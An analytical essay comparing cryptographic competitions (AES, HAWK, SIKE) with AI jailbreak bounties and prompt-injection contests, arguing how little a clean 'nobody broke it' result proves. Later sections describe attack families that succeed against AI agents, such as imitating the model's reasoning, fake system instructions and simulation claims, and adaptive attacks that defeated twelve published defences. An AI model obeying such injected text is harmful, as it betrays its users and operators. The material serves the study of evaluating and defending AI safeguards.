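Real early failure rates can be much higher than in Bernstein's example. Cryptanalysts publicly broke five of the fifteen AES candidates within a year, which suggests that p(12) is about 1/3, though he warns that a serious estimate would need far more data. A higher early rate changes the winner's risk only slightly. If 333 of the 1,000 designs fell early and 10 fell later, the winner's risk would be 10/667, or 1.5%. If 100 fell early and 50 fell later, it would be 5.6%. A long list of eliminated candidates is therefore weak evidence of the winner's security. The useful evidence is how often designs that looked fine after three years have failed since.

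The model assumes that designs are broken independently of one another. But cryptanalysts often extend an attack on one design to a similar one, so a new idea can break several surviving designs at once, and a thousand related designs provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones. Bernstein also assumes that competition entries are no weaker than other designs and that the public eventually finds every attack a secret attacker would find, and he calls both assumptions optimistic.

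Organisers also don't pick winners at random, because they prefer fast designs. Suppose that half of the 900 survivors are fast and that eight of the ten late breaks hit fast ones. An organiser who picks a fast survivor has an 8/450, or 1.8%, chance of choosing one that is later broken. Bernstein leaves open whether fast designs fail more often, and notes that a fast design also gives users more room to add rounds.

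### Two designs that lasted more than a decade

MD5 would have easily passed a 36-month competition, since nobody publicly broke it until 12 years after its publication. Cryptanalysts had issued warnings before then, including a prediction that existing techniques would eventually produce collisions. According to an analysis that Bernstein cites, the designers of the Flame malware used a previously unknown variant of the best published attack on MD5, and they may have developed it before that attack appeared. Someone can therefore be exploiting a design that has no published break.

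SIKE used the SIDH method, which appeared in 2011. Its inventors claimed it was orders of magnitude faster than earlier systems built on the same kind of mathematics. Cloudflare and Google tried SIKE in a large experiment, and someone advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study, praising its small keys. Two teams then broke it independently. Their attacks don't seem to work on one of the older, slower systems, so the faster design was riskier in this case.

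MD5 and SIKE both lasted several times as long as a typical competition before they were broken, so 36 months is too short to expose every flaw. These two examples can't establish a failure rate, because a list of famous late breaks leaves out the designs that remain unbroken. For instance, Bernstein reports that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of CAESAR's winners in the 59 months after their selection.

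### HAWK, after two years of expert review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers presented it at a conference in December 2022 and later entered it in a NIST competition. It was fast, its signatures took only 555 bytes, and it survived two rounds of review. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed it among the nine remaining designs. By June, an Anthropic model had found a much better attack, which the company published on 28 July, about 43 months after the conference.

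A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the grids in HAWK's two full-strength versions have 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. HAWK starts with a very simple grid and disguises it, and its security depends on the difficulty of recognising the original shape. The attack has four steps:

1. Any grid has symmetries, meaning ways of turning or flipping it that leave it looking the same. Earlier researchers had proved that an unusual symmetry of HAWK's grid would give away the secret key, but not that an attacker could find one.
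2. The attacker uses the public key to build a second grid, chosen so that its shortest vector reveals such a symmetry.
3. The attacker finds the vector. This is the expensive step, but it takes far less work than the designers' estimate for the best attack.
4. A known method turns the symmetry into the key.

Straznickas and Weis (2026) give the amount of computation needed to attack the two full-strength versions in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The figures for HAWK-256, a weakened practice version, come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

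| Version | Previous cost of finding the key | New cost | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

Anthropic's summary, that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, therefore slightly overstates the attack. The attack is also still impractical against the full-strength versions, since a machine performing 10^18 operations a second would need about ten million years to do 2^108 of them. But the attack on HAWK-256 runs in a few hours on one server, so people can test the method by running it.

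The model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they helped verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication. One of them, Léo Ducas, explains in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but it would no longer be efficient enough to compete. The team had pushed the design towards maximum efficiency knowing the risk, and in his words "went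 one step too far".

Ducas also says that a person reached similar results later the same week. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies known tools more thoroughly. He thinks too few people have worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He worries less about ciphers such as AES, because their deliberately messy structure is harder to untangle.

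HAWK complicates Bernstein's estimate, because p(M) depends on who is attacking the design. Any failure rate calculated from past competitions reflects what a small community of human experts could find in a given time. If models find the same flaws sooner, a design that survives 36 months of attack in future will deserve more confidence than one that did so in 2020. Designs that only humans have reviewed will deserve less confidence than their age suggests, at least until someone has spent a comparable sum on attacking them with a model.

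An old prize contest also shows that an unclaimed prize doesn't prove a challenge is hard. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered $10,000 for each of its harder challenges on McEliece, an encryption system. Each challenge was numbered by how many bits of work a simple brute-force attack would need, and the highest that anyone solved before the deadline was 83. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) reported solving number 252 in just over six minutes on a laptop, with an attack he had developed in experiments with AI. He also solved four others, and the five together would have earned him $50,000 during the contest. The attack works only for certain parameters, and he doesn't claim that it breaks the standardised version of McEliece.

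### Near misses

Unbroken designs can have very different histories. In 2000, cryptanalysts could attack seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. The only attacks to go further since then barely beat brute force, and even the improved attack that Anthropic's model found in 2026 covers seven. Such slow progress over a quarter of a century is good reason to expect the remaining rounds to hold.

By contrast, Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close to breaking HAWK. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. NIST had also asked for more study of the mathematical problem HAWK depends on.

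The last near miss came in June 2026, when Cong Ling and three colleagues published a method that they thought would find HAWK keys efficiently if four assumptions held. Saarinen spent 48 hours implementing it with the help of AI models and found that one assumption failed. In small trials, a crucial step worked 17 times out of 2,467. When he doubled the size of the problem, it failed all 51 times. Someone who counted only successful breaks would have seen HAWK pass another test in early July, three weeks before the real attack appeared. Ling wrote afterwards that AI had outpaced his team twice, by finding a better attack and by exposing the mistake in theirs.

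An organiser should therefore ask how close the failed attacks came and whether newer ones are getting closer. For a cipher, the security margin shows this, since anyone can look up how many rounds attackers have broken and when. AI bounty organisers rarely publish an equivalent.

### Attacks that nobody was looking for

Even a large margin covers only the kinds of attack that people tried. Rijndael's designers and NIST both stated that its table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. But a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so some lookups take longer than others.

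In the first round of AES, a program combines each byte of the plaintext with a byte of the key and uses the result as a position in a lookup table. An attacker who knows the plaintext and times many encryptions can work out which positions the program probably used, and from those the key. Adding rounds wouldn't help, because the first round leaks the information. Programmers can avoid the lookups, but on many platforms AES depends on them for its speed.

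None of this contradicts the cryptanalysis of Rijndael. The mathematicians studied a function that turns one block into another, and a mathematical function has no running time. Users run a program on a physical machine, and an attacker can measure how long it takes.

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI bounty. A model that resists every attempt to extract answers about pathogens may still explain how to attack a bank, or obey instructions hidden in an email. "No universal jailbreak" is also a narrow claim. An organiser can truthfully report it even if testers found dozens of techniques that each work on one or two forbidden questions.

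### Anthropic's results from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has reported more of these results than most developers. It has also changed its safeguards between tests, so the rows below describe four different targets.

| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Private programme, 2024 | 183 active participants, more than 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | More than 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | One, plus one borderline |
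| Red-teaming up to January 2026 | 198,000 attempts, more than 1,700 hours | None |
| Bounty before the launch of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | More than 1,000 hours | None |

The private programme lasted two months and ended without a complete success. Anthropic then opened newer classifiers to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants who made some progress and $55,000 in rewards to four teams. The first complete success came on the sixth day. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have announced that nobody had fully succeeded this time either.

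Anthropic's next bounty, in May 2025, tested an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the bounty ended, Anthropic announced a successor programme but gave no figures for participants, hours or jailbreaks. Gaps like this make a series of favourable results harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the unreported tests went equally well.

CNAS (2026) notes that by January 2026 the company could again report no universal jailbreaks, although testers had found narrower ones. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a new method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Attackers had struggled with closed models partly because they couldn't see the internal parameters, and CNAS presents the method as progress on that problem. The 198,000 failed attempts predate the method, so they are weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would resist it.

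According to ITPro, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its bounty on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours and that outside red-teaming organisations had found none either. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards, and 11 older jailbreaks from 0DIN's collection had worked. Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing. These findings don't refute Anthropic's claim, since nobody has shown that any of these techniques was universal. On 30 June, Anthropic said that it still knew of no universal jailbreak and described all the jailbreaks reported so far as minor.

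In later documents, Anthropic applies a different test to the next version, Fable 5.1, and reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Severity depends on more than how widely a technique works, so this isn't the same as finding no universal jailbreak. Readers therefore can't treat the two statements as one continuous record.

### What zero successes in n attempts implies

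If attempts are independent and each has the same small chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n straight failures. For large n, that p is close to 3/n.

If none of 198,000 attempts succeeds, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1 in 66,000. At that rate, a million further attempts by the public would produce about 15 successes, so the result can't rule out regular failures in a popular product.

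The same calculation works for hours. Zero successes in 3,000 hours, as in the 2024 programme, is compatible with one every 1,000 hours. If the February 2025 demonstration had used the same system, its 3,700 hours could have turned up three or four universal jailbreaks without contradicting the earlier result. It actually turned up one or two. The Fable 5 bounty supports a weaker conclusion, because 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with one every 330 hours or so. Anthropic's safeguards probably improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but the bounty's hours alone can't show it. (The outside testers' work adds to the evidence.)

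However, attempts are not independent, most obviously because participants repeat themselves. They made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, or one every 31 seconds, which is too fast for each to be a new idea. If the attempts were all variations on 100 basic ideas, n should be 100, and the chance that the next idea works could be as high as 3%. Participants who read the same forums also tend to try the same things.

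Attackers also learn from failure. Suppose an attack requires 20 yes-or-no choices, all of which must be right. Someone who guesses blindly has about one chance in a million on each attempt. If each failure instead reveals whether one particular choice was right, the attacker needs at most 21 attempts. The first 20 may all fail, and the formula would then put the chance of success on the next attempt at no more than 14%, even though success is certain. Real safeguards reveal much less, but the February 2025 demonstration followed a similar pattern. After five days of failure, four entrants got through all eight questions in quick succession.

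Repetition and learning both make a failure to break the target weaker evidence of security than the formula suggests. Banning attackers after a few suspicious requests is a real defence because it can slow their learning. But if the developer applies the same bans during a bounty, the result provides little evidence of what a patient attacker with many accounts could do.

### What to publish with a clean result

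"Nobody broke it" is hard to interpret without five other pieces of information:

- How much work people did. The organiser should give the number of participants, hours and attempts, and show how the hours were spread. A thousand people who each try for an hour will mostly repeat the same easy ideas, whereas ten people with 100 hours each can develop something new.
- How skilled the attackers were. If each of ten experts has an independent 5% chance of finding an existing flaw, all ten will miss it 60% of the time. A hundred such experts would all miss it less than 1% of the time. The organiser could say how many participants had previously broken a comparable system.
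- What access they had, including whether they could see why a request failed, how many requests they could make, and whether they risked a ban.
- The rules, especially the definition of success, the reward, the time limit and whether participants could use automated attacks.
- Which system they attacked, down to the versions of the model and classifiers and the dates of any changes.

The number of hours spent attacking a target needs careful interpretation. The UK's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5 in no more than six hours, so a few hours from an expert team can test a target better than hundreds from other people. Effort by AI models is just as uneven. When Anthropic first set its model to work on AES with fewer rounds, the model stopped quickly and reported that there was nothing easy to find. It found the improved attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for new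 ideas. A log of those first runs would have recorded plenty of computing time and no break, despite the model's little effort.

The organiser should also publish the near misses. For a contest with eight questions, it could report how many people got past each number of questions, and when. If the best attacker got past two questions in the first week and seven in the last, the safeguards were probably about to fail. These counts would give AI safeguards something like a cipher's security margin without revealing how the attacks worked.

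Another useful figure is how many harmless requests the safeguards refused during the test. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, so some of its resistance to jailbreaks came from blocking harmless requests too. If Anthropic later relaxes the classifiers to refuse fewer of these requests, the finding that nobody broke them will no longer apply.

An organiser can test its attackers as well as its target by secretly including an older system with a known weakness and seeing whether participants find it. If they break the old system in a day but fail to break the new one in two months, the new one is very likely stronger. If they break neither, the result mainly shows that the contest attracted the wrong people, or too few.

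Outsiders who can't run tests have only the developer's documentation to go on. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* set out to judge how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's account was, not to test the models. Such a review can show that a number is missing or a claim can't be checked, but not whether the safeguards would survive another thousand hours of testing.

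## Keeping and reusing the findings

People who took no part in a contest may still want its results, either to attack the next system or to design it. A finding counts as durable knowledge if they can do five things with it:

1. locate it in a paper, catalogue or archive
2. repeat it and get the same result
3. compare it with earlier findings
4. extend it, by attacking more of the target or attacking it for less
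5. use it in the next design

The published attacks on AES pass all five tests. Results from AI contests do best on the fifth test, because developers use them to train new models, and worst on the second and third.

### Attacks on AES from 1998 to 2026

Rijndael's designers published the first strong attack on their own cipher when they submitted it. Lucks reports in *Attacking Seven Rounds of Rijndael under 192-bit and 256-bit Keys* that their "Square attack" beat exhaustive search on versions with a 128-bit key and up to six rounds. The table tracks attacks on AES-128 from that point on. The early figures come from *A possible intrinsic weakness of AES and other cryptosystems*, and most of the later ones from *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Jean, Derbez and Fouque, 2012). The last row comes from *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic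 Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini).

| Year | Rounds | Method | Chosen blocks | Time (encryptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6 | Square | 2^32 | 2^72 |
| 2000 | 6 | Partial sums | 2^34.6 | 2^44 |
| 2000 | 7 | Partial sums | nearly all 2^128 | 2^120 |
| 2008 | 7 | Impossible differential | 2^112.2 | 2^117.2 |
| 2010 | 7 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2010 | 7 | Impossible differential | 2^106.2 | 2^110.2 |
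| 2013 | 7 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | 7 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

In 26 years, the time needed to attack seven rounds of AES-128 fell by a factor of about a billion, but nobody extended these methods to an eighth round. A designer who wants to know whether ten rounds are enough needs both facts and can find them in a few published papers.

Because everyone reports the same quantities, readers can also catch mistakes. Nasr and Carlini call the 2010 meet-in-the-middle attack the first on seven-round AES-128 to beat exhaustive search, but the table lists earlier ones from 2000 and 2008. Later cryptanalysts corrected the time for a different seven-round attack from about 2^107 to 2^113.

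The six-round record shows how long a finding can stay useful. In 2000, Ferguson, Kelsey and colleagues sped up the Square attack in *Improved Cryptanalysis of Rijndael* by reorganising its sums to reuse intermediate results. Nobody beat their time until 2024, when Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Partial Sums Meet FFT*, combined the method with a rival technique from 2014. They also compared the cost of running the three best attacks on Amazon's cloud computers and published their code. The best six-round attack now takes about 2^40 encryptions.

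### How the 2026 attack builds on earlier ones

The seven-round attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 is the fourth step in a line of work that began in 2008, and each later step kept most of the previous one.

The attacker encrypts 256 plaintexts that differ in only one byte after the first round, then looks at one byte of each block four rounds later, which gives a list of 256 byte values. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list. The attacker can therefore compute every possible list in advance and store them in a table. The attacker then guesses the few key bytes that affect the outer rounds, undoes those rounds, and checks whether the resulting list is in the table, which it almost never is if the guess is wrong.

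A table with 2^200 entries is useless against a 128-bit key, so in 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to cut it to 2^127 entries. They also ignored the order of the values in each list, so the attacker no longer had to guess the key byte that determines the order. In 2013 Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced the table to 2^80 entries, or 2^88 in a version that needs less data.

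Mythos removed the need to guess one more key byte. AES's lookup table first replaces a byte with its inverse, in an arithmetic with 256 elements where adding means XOR. It then applies a fixed linear step and adds a constant. If the attacker adds two values that both include the unknown key byte, the key byte and the constant cancel. After undoing the linear step and taking the inverse, the attacker has a value g that is related to the stored value d by

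g = s²/d + s

Here s is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole list. The attacker's list is therefore the list of stored inverses, multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. Taking differences between entries removes the shift, and taking ratios of suitable sums of those differences removes the multiplier. The attacker can look up the resulting fingerprint without knowing the key byte, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256.

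The simplest way to compute the fingerprint takes about 2^19 lookups per guess, which would have cancelled the whole gain. The model found shortcuts that reduce this to between 388 and 1,690, compared with 1,280 for the 2013 method. Anthropic describes the result as 200 to 800 times faster. That is correct for time alone, but the attacker still needs 2^105 chosen blocks. A machine performing 10^18 encryptions a second would need up to about a century for the new attack's computation and 1.3 million years to encrypt the data. When Nasr and Carlini rebalance the attack so that time, data and memory are about equal, the largest of the three falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

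Nobody can run the full-size attack, so the two researchers tested its parts. They proved that the right key always gives a matching fingerprint, and used the proof checker Lean to help show that wrong keys rarely do. They also timed the basic operations and ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with 24-bit blocks. The model produced the idea within a week, and the researchers needed nearly a month to check it. Writing in Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green still doubts that the theoretical gain would fully carry over to running time.

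*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, by another group (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also uses the inverse inside the lookup table to reduce the time and memory needed for the 2013 attack. The paper appeared in a public archive one day after Anthropic's release, so the group had probably started work well before that. Both groups could start from the same published attack and measure their progress against it.

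### The rebound attack, from SHA-3 to AES

The 2013 step used a method that cryptanalysts developed during the SHA-3 competition. In 2009 Florian Mendel and three colleagues introduced the rebound attack against weakened versions of two hash functions, Whirlpool and the SHA-3 candidate Grøstl, both of which have a structure similar to AES. A hash function has no secret key, so the attacker can start in the middle and work outwards:

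1. Choose a difference between two inputs just before a layer of lookup tables, and another difference just after it.
2. For each byte, find the values that turn the first difference into the second. On average there is about one, so the attacker gets the actual values almost for free.
3. Compute outwards in both directions and check whether the differences develop as required. Only this step depends on luck, so it accounts for most of the trials.

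Someone attacking a cipher can't choose the values in the middle, because they depend on the secret key. Derbez, Fouque and Jean instead used the reasoning behind a method for finding collisions in hash functions to count the possible values. They found that ten bytes determine everything the attacker has to store, down from 24 in the 2010 attack, which made it easier to find AES keys.

The method is still in use. In November 2026, *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* reported the first practical collision for six-round AES used as a hash function with a fixed starting value, found by searching from the middle in this way. The paper also gives a collision method for seven rounds, where the attacker may choose the starting value, that is about 2^24 times faster than a 2022 result for the same task.

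Researchers have applied other findings across designs too. In *Triangulating Meet-in-the-Middle Attack*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace meet-in-the-middle attacks back to one that Diffie and Hellman described in 1977 against double encryption with DES. Leurent and Pernot discovered that AES-128's key expansion splits into four independent parts, which nobody had described in more than 20 years of analysis. This explained an odd weakness in mixFeed, a candidate in a later NIST competition.

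Designers also use these findings. Rijndael's designers chose the inverse for their lookup table because it strongly resists differential cryptanalysis. The formula also made it easy to see that the table hid no trapdoor. The 2026 attack exploits the same formula, so a future designer has to weigh that weakness against the protection it provides.

### CryptanalysisBench: competition records as a test

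*The SHA-3 Zoo* made attacks easy to find, and the competition records have since become a source of tasks for AI models. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 tasks based on designs from four NIST competitions and a few other designs. These include all 15 AES candidates, 50 SHA-3 candidates and a version of FEAL.

A model gets a design's source code and writes a program to attack it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only permitted queries. If the attack still works with a fresh key, the model has succeeded, and nobody has to judge its reasoning.

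Practical attacks already exist for 49 of the designs. The five models tested each broke between 32 and 42 of these, which could partly reflect memory of published papers. The researchers therefore read the models' working and found that the method often differed from the published one. Of the other 142 designs, the models each broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for small devices, through a flaw that the researchers believe was new.

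A language model helped scale down many of the designs for the benchmark's easier versions, and it sometimes introduced flaws that the tested models then exploited. Still, the rejected designs have become useful again because NIST published them in full, including those eliminated in the first round. By contrast, when a developer retires a model after a bounty, outsiders normally have nothing left to test.

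### Two contests on AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on Gray Swan's contest of March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The 22 models faced 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark. Trying one attack per forbidden behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and trying ten produced them for nearly all behaviours on most models. Two of the models tested on the benchmark had not been in the contest.

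*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, describes a smaller contest, which was stricter because most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in these rates, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They succeeded most often against agents that use tools such as email (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a computer screen (3.1%) and agents that write code (2.5%).

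The overall success rates were 3.4% in the first contest and 3.2% in the second, a year apart. These figures don't show whether agents made progress, because the models, scenarios and rules for success had all changed. Cryptanalysts, by contrast, can directly compare attacks from 2000 and 2026.

### Why attacks on strong models transfer

The most promising result in both papers is that attacks can transfer, meaning that an attack that beat one model also works on another. After the 2026 contest, the organisers tried a selection of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked in 25% to 64% of tries against other vulnerable models, but in only 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none against Opus 4.5. The 2025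 contest showed the same pattern with older models.

The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Selection alone could produce much of the pattern. Crude and clever attacks both beat weak models, so a sample of the attacks that succeed against them will be mostly crude. Only clever attacks beat a strong model, and these work on weaker ones too. But if strength were all that mattered, the 44 attacks should have worked nearly every time on other models, so chance and differences between models must also matter.

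The percentages come from only 44 attacks, and they may overstate how often attacks transfer, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Still, an attack that beats the strongest available model deserves an urgent warning to other developers, while a warning about one that beats only a weak model can usually wait.

### Why breaks rose in line with attempts

In the 2026 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The success rate would have fallen if the contestants had been using up a limited supply of weaknesses, and risen if they had steadily become more skilled.

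Reuse is a likely reason for the straight line. A contestant who finds a trick that works can change a few words and try it on the next scenario or model, with a similar chance of success each time. One person made 63 nearly identical attacks on 21 scenarios and nine models by telling the agent it was in a simulation. The organisers removed exact copies but not close variations. New scenarios also arrived in waves, so contestants always had fresh targets for old tricks. The curves for some models did steepen for a while, apparently when someone found a trick that worked widely.

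The organisers sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, so many of the 8,648 successes used the same ones and shouldn't be counted as separate discoveries. A cryptanalyst who used one method to recover a thousand AES keys would report one attack. The straight line is good evidence that more attempts would have produced more breaks, but it doesn't show whether contestants were still learning anything new.

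### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested whether published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections worked as well as their designers had reported. They chose 12 defences of four types and adapted their attacks to each. Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, another main contributor, later checked the AES attack.

| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
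|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that restate the user's task or warn against harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
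| Secret test | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a task hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | All cases for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

The automated attacks all used a program that tried an attack, then used the system's response to improve the next one. Against MELON, the program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy had therefore provided little protection, though the success rate did rise once the design was known, as Kerckhoffs would have predicted.

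On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together broke every one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because hundreds of people took part and only one had to succeed in each scenario, but someone defending a popular product also faces many people at once.

The originally reported success rates for attacks on most of the 12 defences were near zero. The designers had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of adapted ones. The original figures were accurate for the attacks tested, but readers could easily mistake them for a measure of security.

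Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers. In 2017 and 2018, they broke a series of published defences by adapting known attacks to each one. Those papers were easy to find, yet many designers of defences for language models went back to testing against fixed lists. A finding can therefore be public, repeatable and well known in a neighbouring field but still fail the fifth test because nobody uses it.

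### Defences and contests since

A contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box in September 2025 gives some support for combining defences. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 active teams took on 11 challenges. About 98% solved the first, often with familiar tricks such as putting a request in an unusual format. Only 34% solved the last, which required several steps to get past role-based access controls. However, 47 teams never tried it, and 44% of those that did solved it, so such defences would hinder casual attackers without stopping determined ones.

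Attackers have also become better at reusing old work. *Claudini* describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents started with a library of more than 30 published attack methods and produced better ones for open-weight models. The experimenters gave every method the same amount of computing to make the comparison fair. Cryptanalysts work in a similar way, and this approach may soon reverse the finding that people beat programs.

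*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* recommends changing the system around the model. A designer can restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text out of its decisions about which actions to take. For example, an email assistant could decide its list of actions from the user's request before it opens any message. A malicious message might then corrupt a summary but couldn't add a payment. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke restricts the agent in this way. The restriction would also stop the assistant from acting on a genuine request in an email.

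### What lasts and what fades

Of the findings, families of attacks stay useful the longest. In 2025, contestants often succeeded by writing text that imitated the model's own reasoning. A year later, on newer models, the same approach had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. Fake system instructions also worked in both contests. Bozdemir and colleagues match each of their challenges to two public lists of AI security risks, so readers can find related problems under the same headings.

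The family only weakly predicts whether an attempt will succeed, though. Attempts with fake reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. By contrast, a cryptanalyst who knows the method and the number of rounds can calculate the resources an attack will need.

Testing methods also last. The practice of adapting attacks to each defence and the software for running a contest will work on future models. Design rules such as keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions will also still apply, because they don't depend on how a particular model behaves.

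Successful attacks are useful for longer as training data than as individual prompts, because a developer can train a new model on thousands of them and make it resist close variations. But the results for MetaSecAlign and the other trained defences show that this protection may not extend to an attacker who adapts.

Specific prompts stop working soonest, and some fail on the next attempt. Fewer of 0DIN's old jailbreaks worked on each newer Claude model, although 0DIN couldn't finish testing Fable 5.

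Success rates and rankings become outdated along with the models they describe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the 2026 contest by a wide margin, but in the rerun attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier. The organisers plan to use new scenarios and current models in each later contest. This keeps the results relevant to people choosing a product but makes them harder to compare between contests.

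### Changing targets, secrecy or missing theory?

Outsiders can't repeat AI attacks mainly because hosted models change or disappear. This can't be the whole explanation, because models with downloadable weights don't change, yet nobody has produced a record like the AES table for any of them.

Secrecy mostly affects the first test. Outsiders can't build on attacks they haven't seen, such as most of those from the 2026 contest. But the designers of the 12 defences had many public attacks to study, and most had published their own methods. More openness would have helped others check their results sooner, but it wouldn't have shown anyone how to calculate a defence's strength.

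The lack of a theory matters most, because it explains why even public attacks on fixed models are so hard to compare and extend. Cryptographers cannot prove AES secure. Jian Guo, who co-wrote the cross-ratio paper, says in NTU's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom* that confidence in AES depends on researchers looking for weaknesses and not finding a fatal one. But its description is simple enough to reason about, so Demirci and Selçuk could prove that 25 bytes determine a list, and later researchers could reduce that number. The weights of an open model describe it just as exactly, but nobody can use them to work out how many more attempts a jailbreak will take after a change in training.

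### The case that AI security is accumulating knowledge

The best evidence that AI models are becoming more resistant comes from trying the same attacks on successive models. In the organisers' rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks and scenarios were the same, so the comparison is fair. The decline in 0DIN's working jailbreaks also suggests progress. Cryptanalysts instead keep the target fixed and measure improvements in the attacks.

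The newer models have probably improved partly by learning to recognise old attacks. But the organisers don't name Google as a partner, so it may never have received these particular attacks for training. In that case, Gemini 3 Pro's improvement came from something more general.

The comparison with AES is also unfair to a young field. Thirteen years passed between the adoption of DES and the publication of differential cryptanalysis. Developers have been running public contests on chatbots only since 2023, and the field already has recurring attack families, reusable software, and a clear demonstration that tests with old attacks are misleading, which is respectable by the standards of cryptography in 1985.

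This argument is convincing for developers, who can see the attacks on their own models and use them when developing the next one. It is weaker for everyone else, because outside researchers learn only the name of a strategy and a success rate. The detailed knowledge stays inside a few companies and could be lost if the people who hold it leave.

Organisers could make more of the findings durable by testing how well attacks transfer to a fixed series of open models, from weak to strong. They could grade each new attack by the strongest model it reliably beats, then report the lowest grade of attack that succeeds against a new product, without publishing the attack. This would give AI security a rough equivalent of the number of cipher rounds broken in cryptanalysis. It would be less exact, because attacks don't transfer perfectly and the best open models may be too weak to separate the most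 dangerous attacks. But results from 2026 and 2030 would share a scale, and anyone with the weights could check that the scale had not changed.
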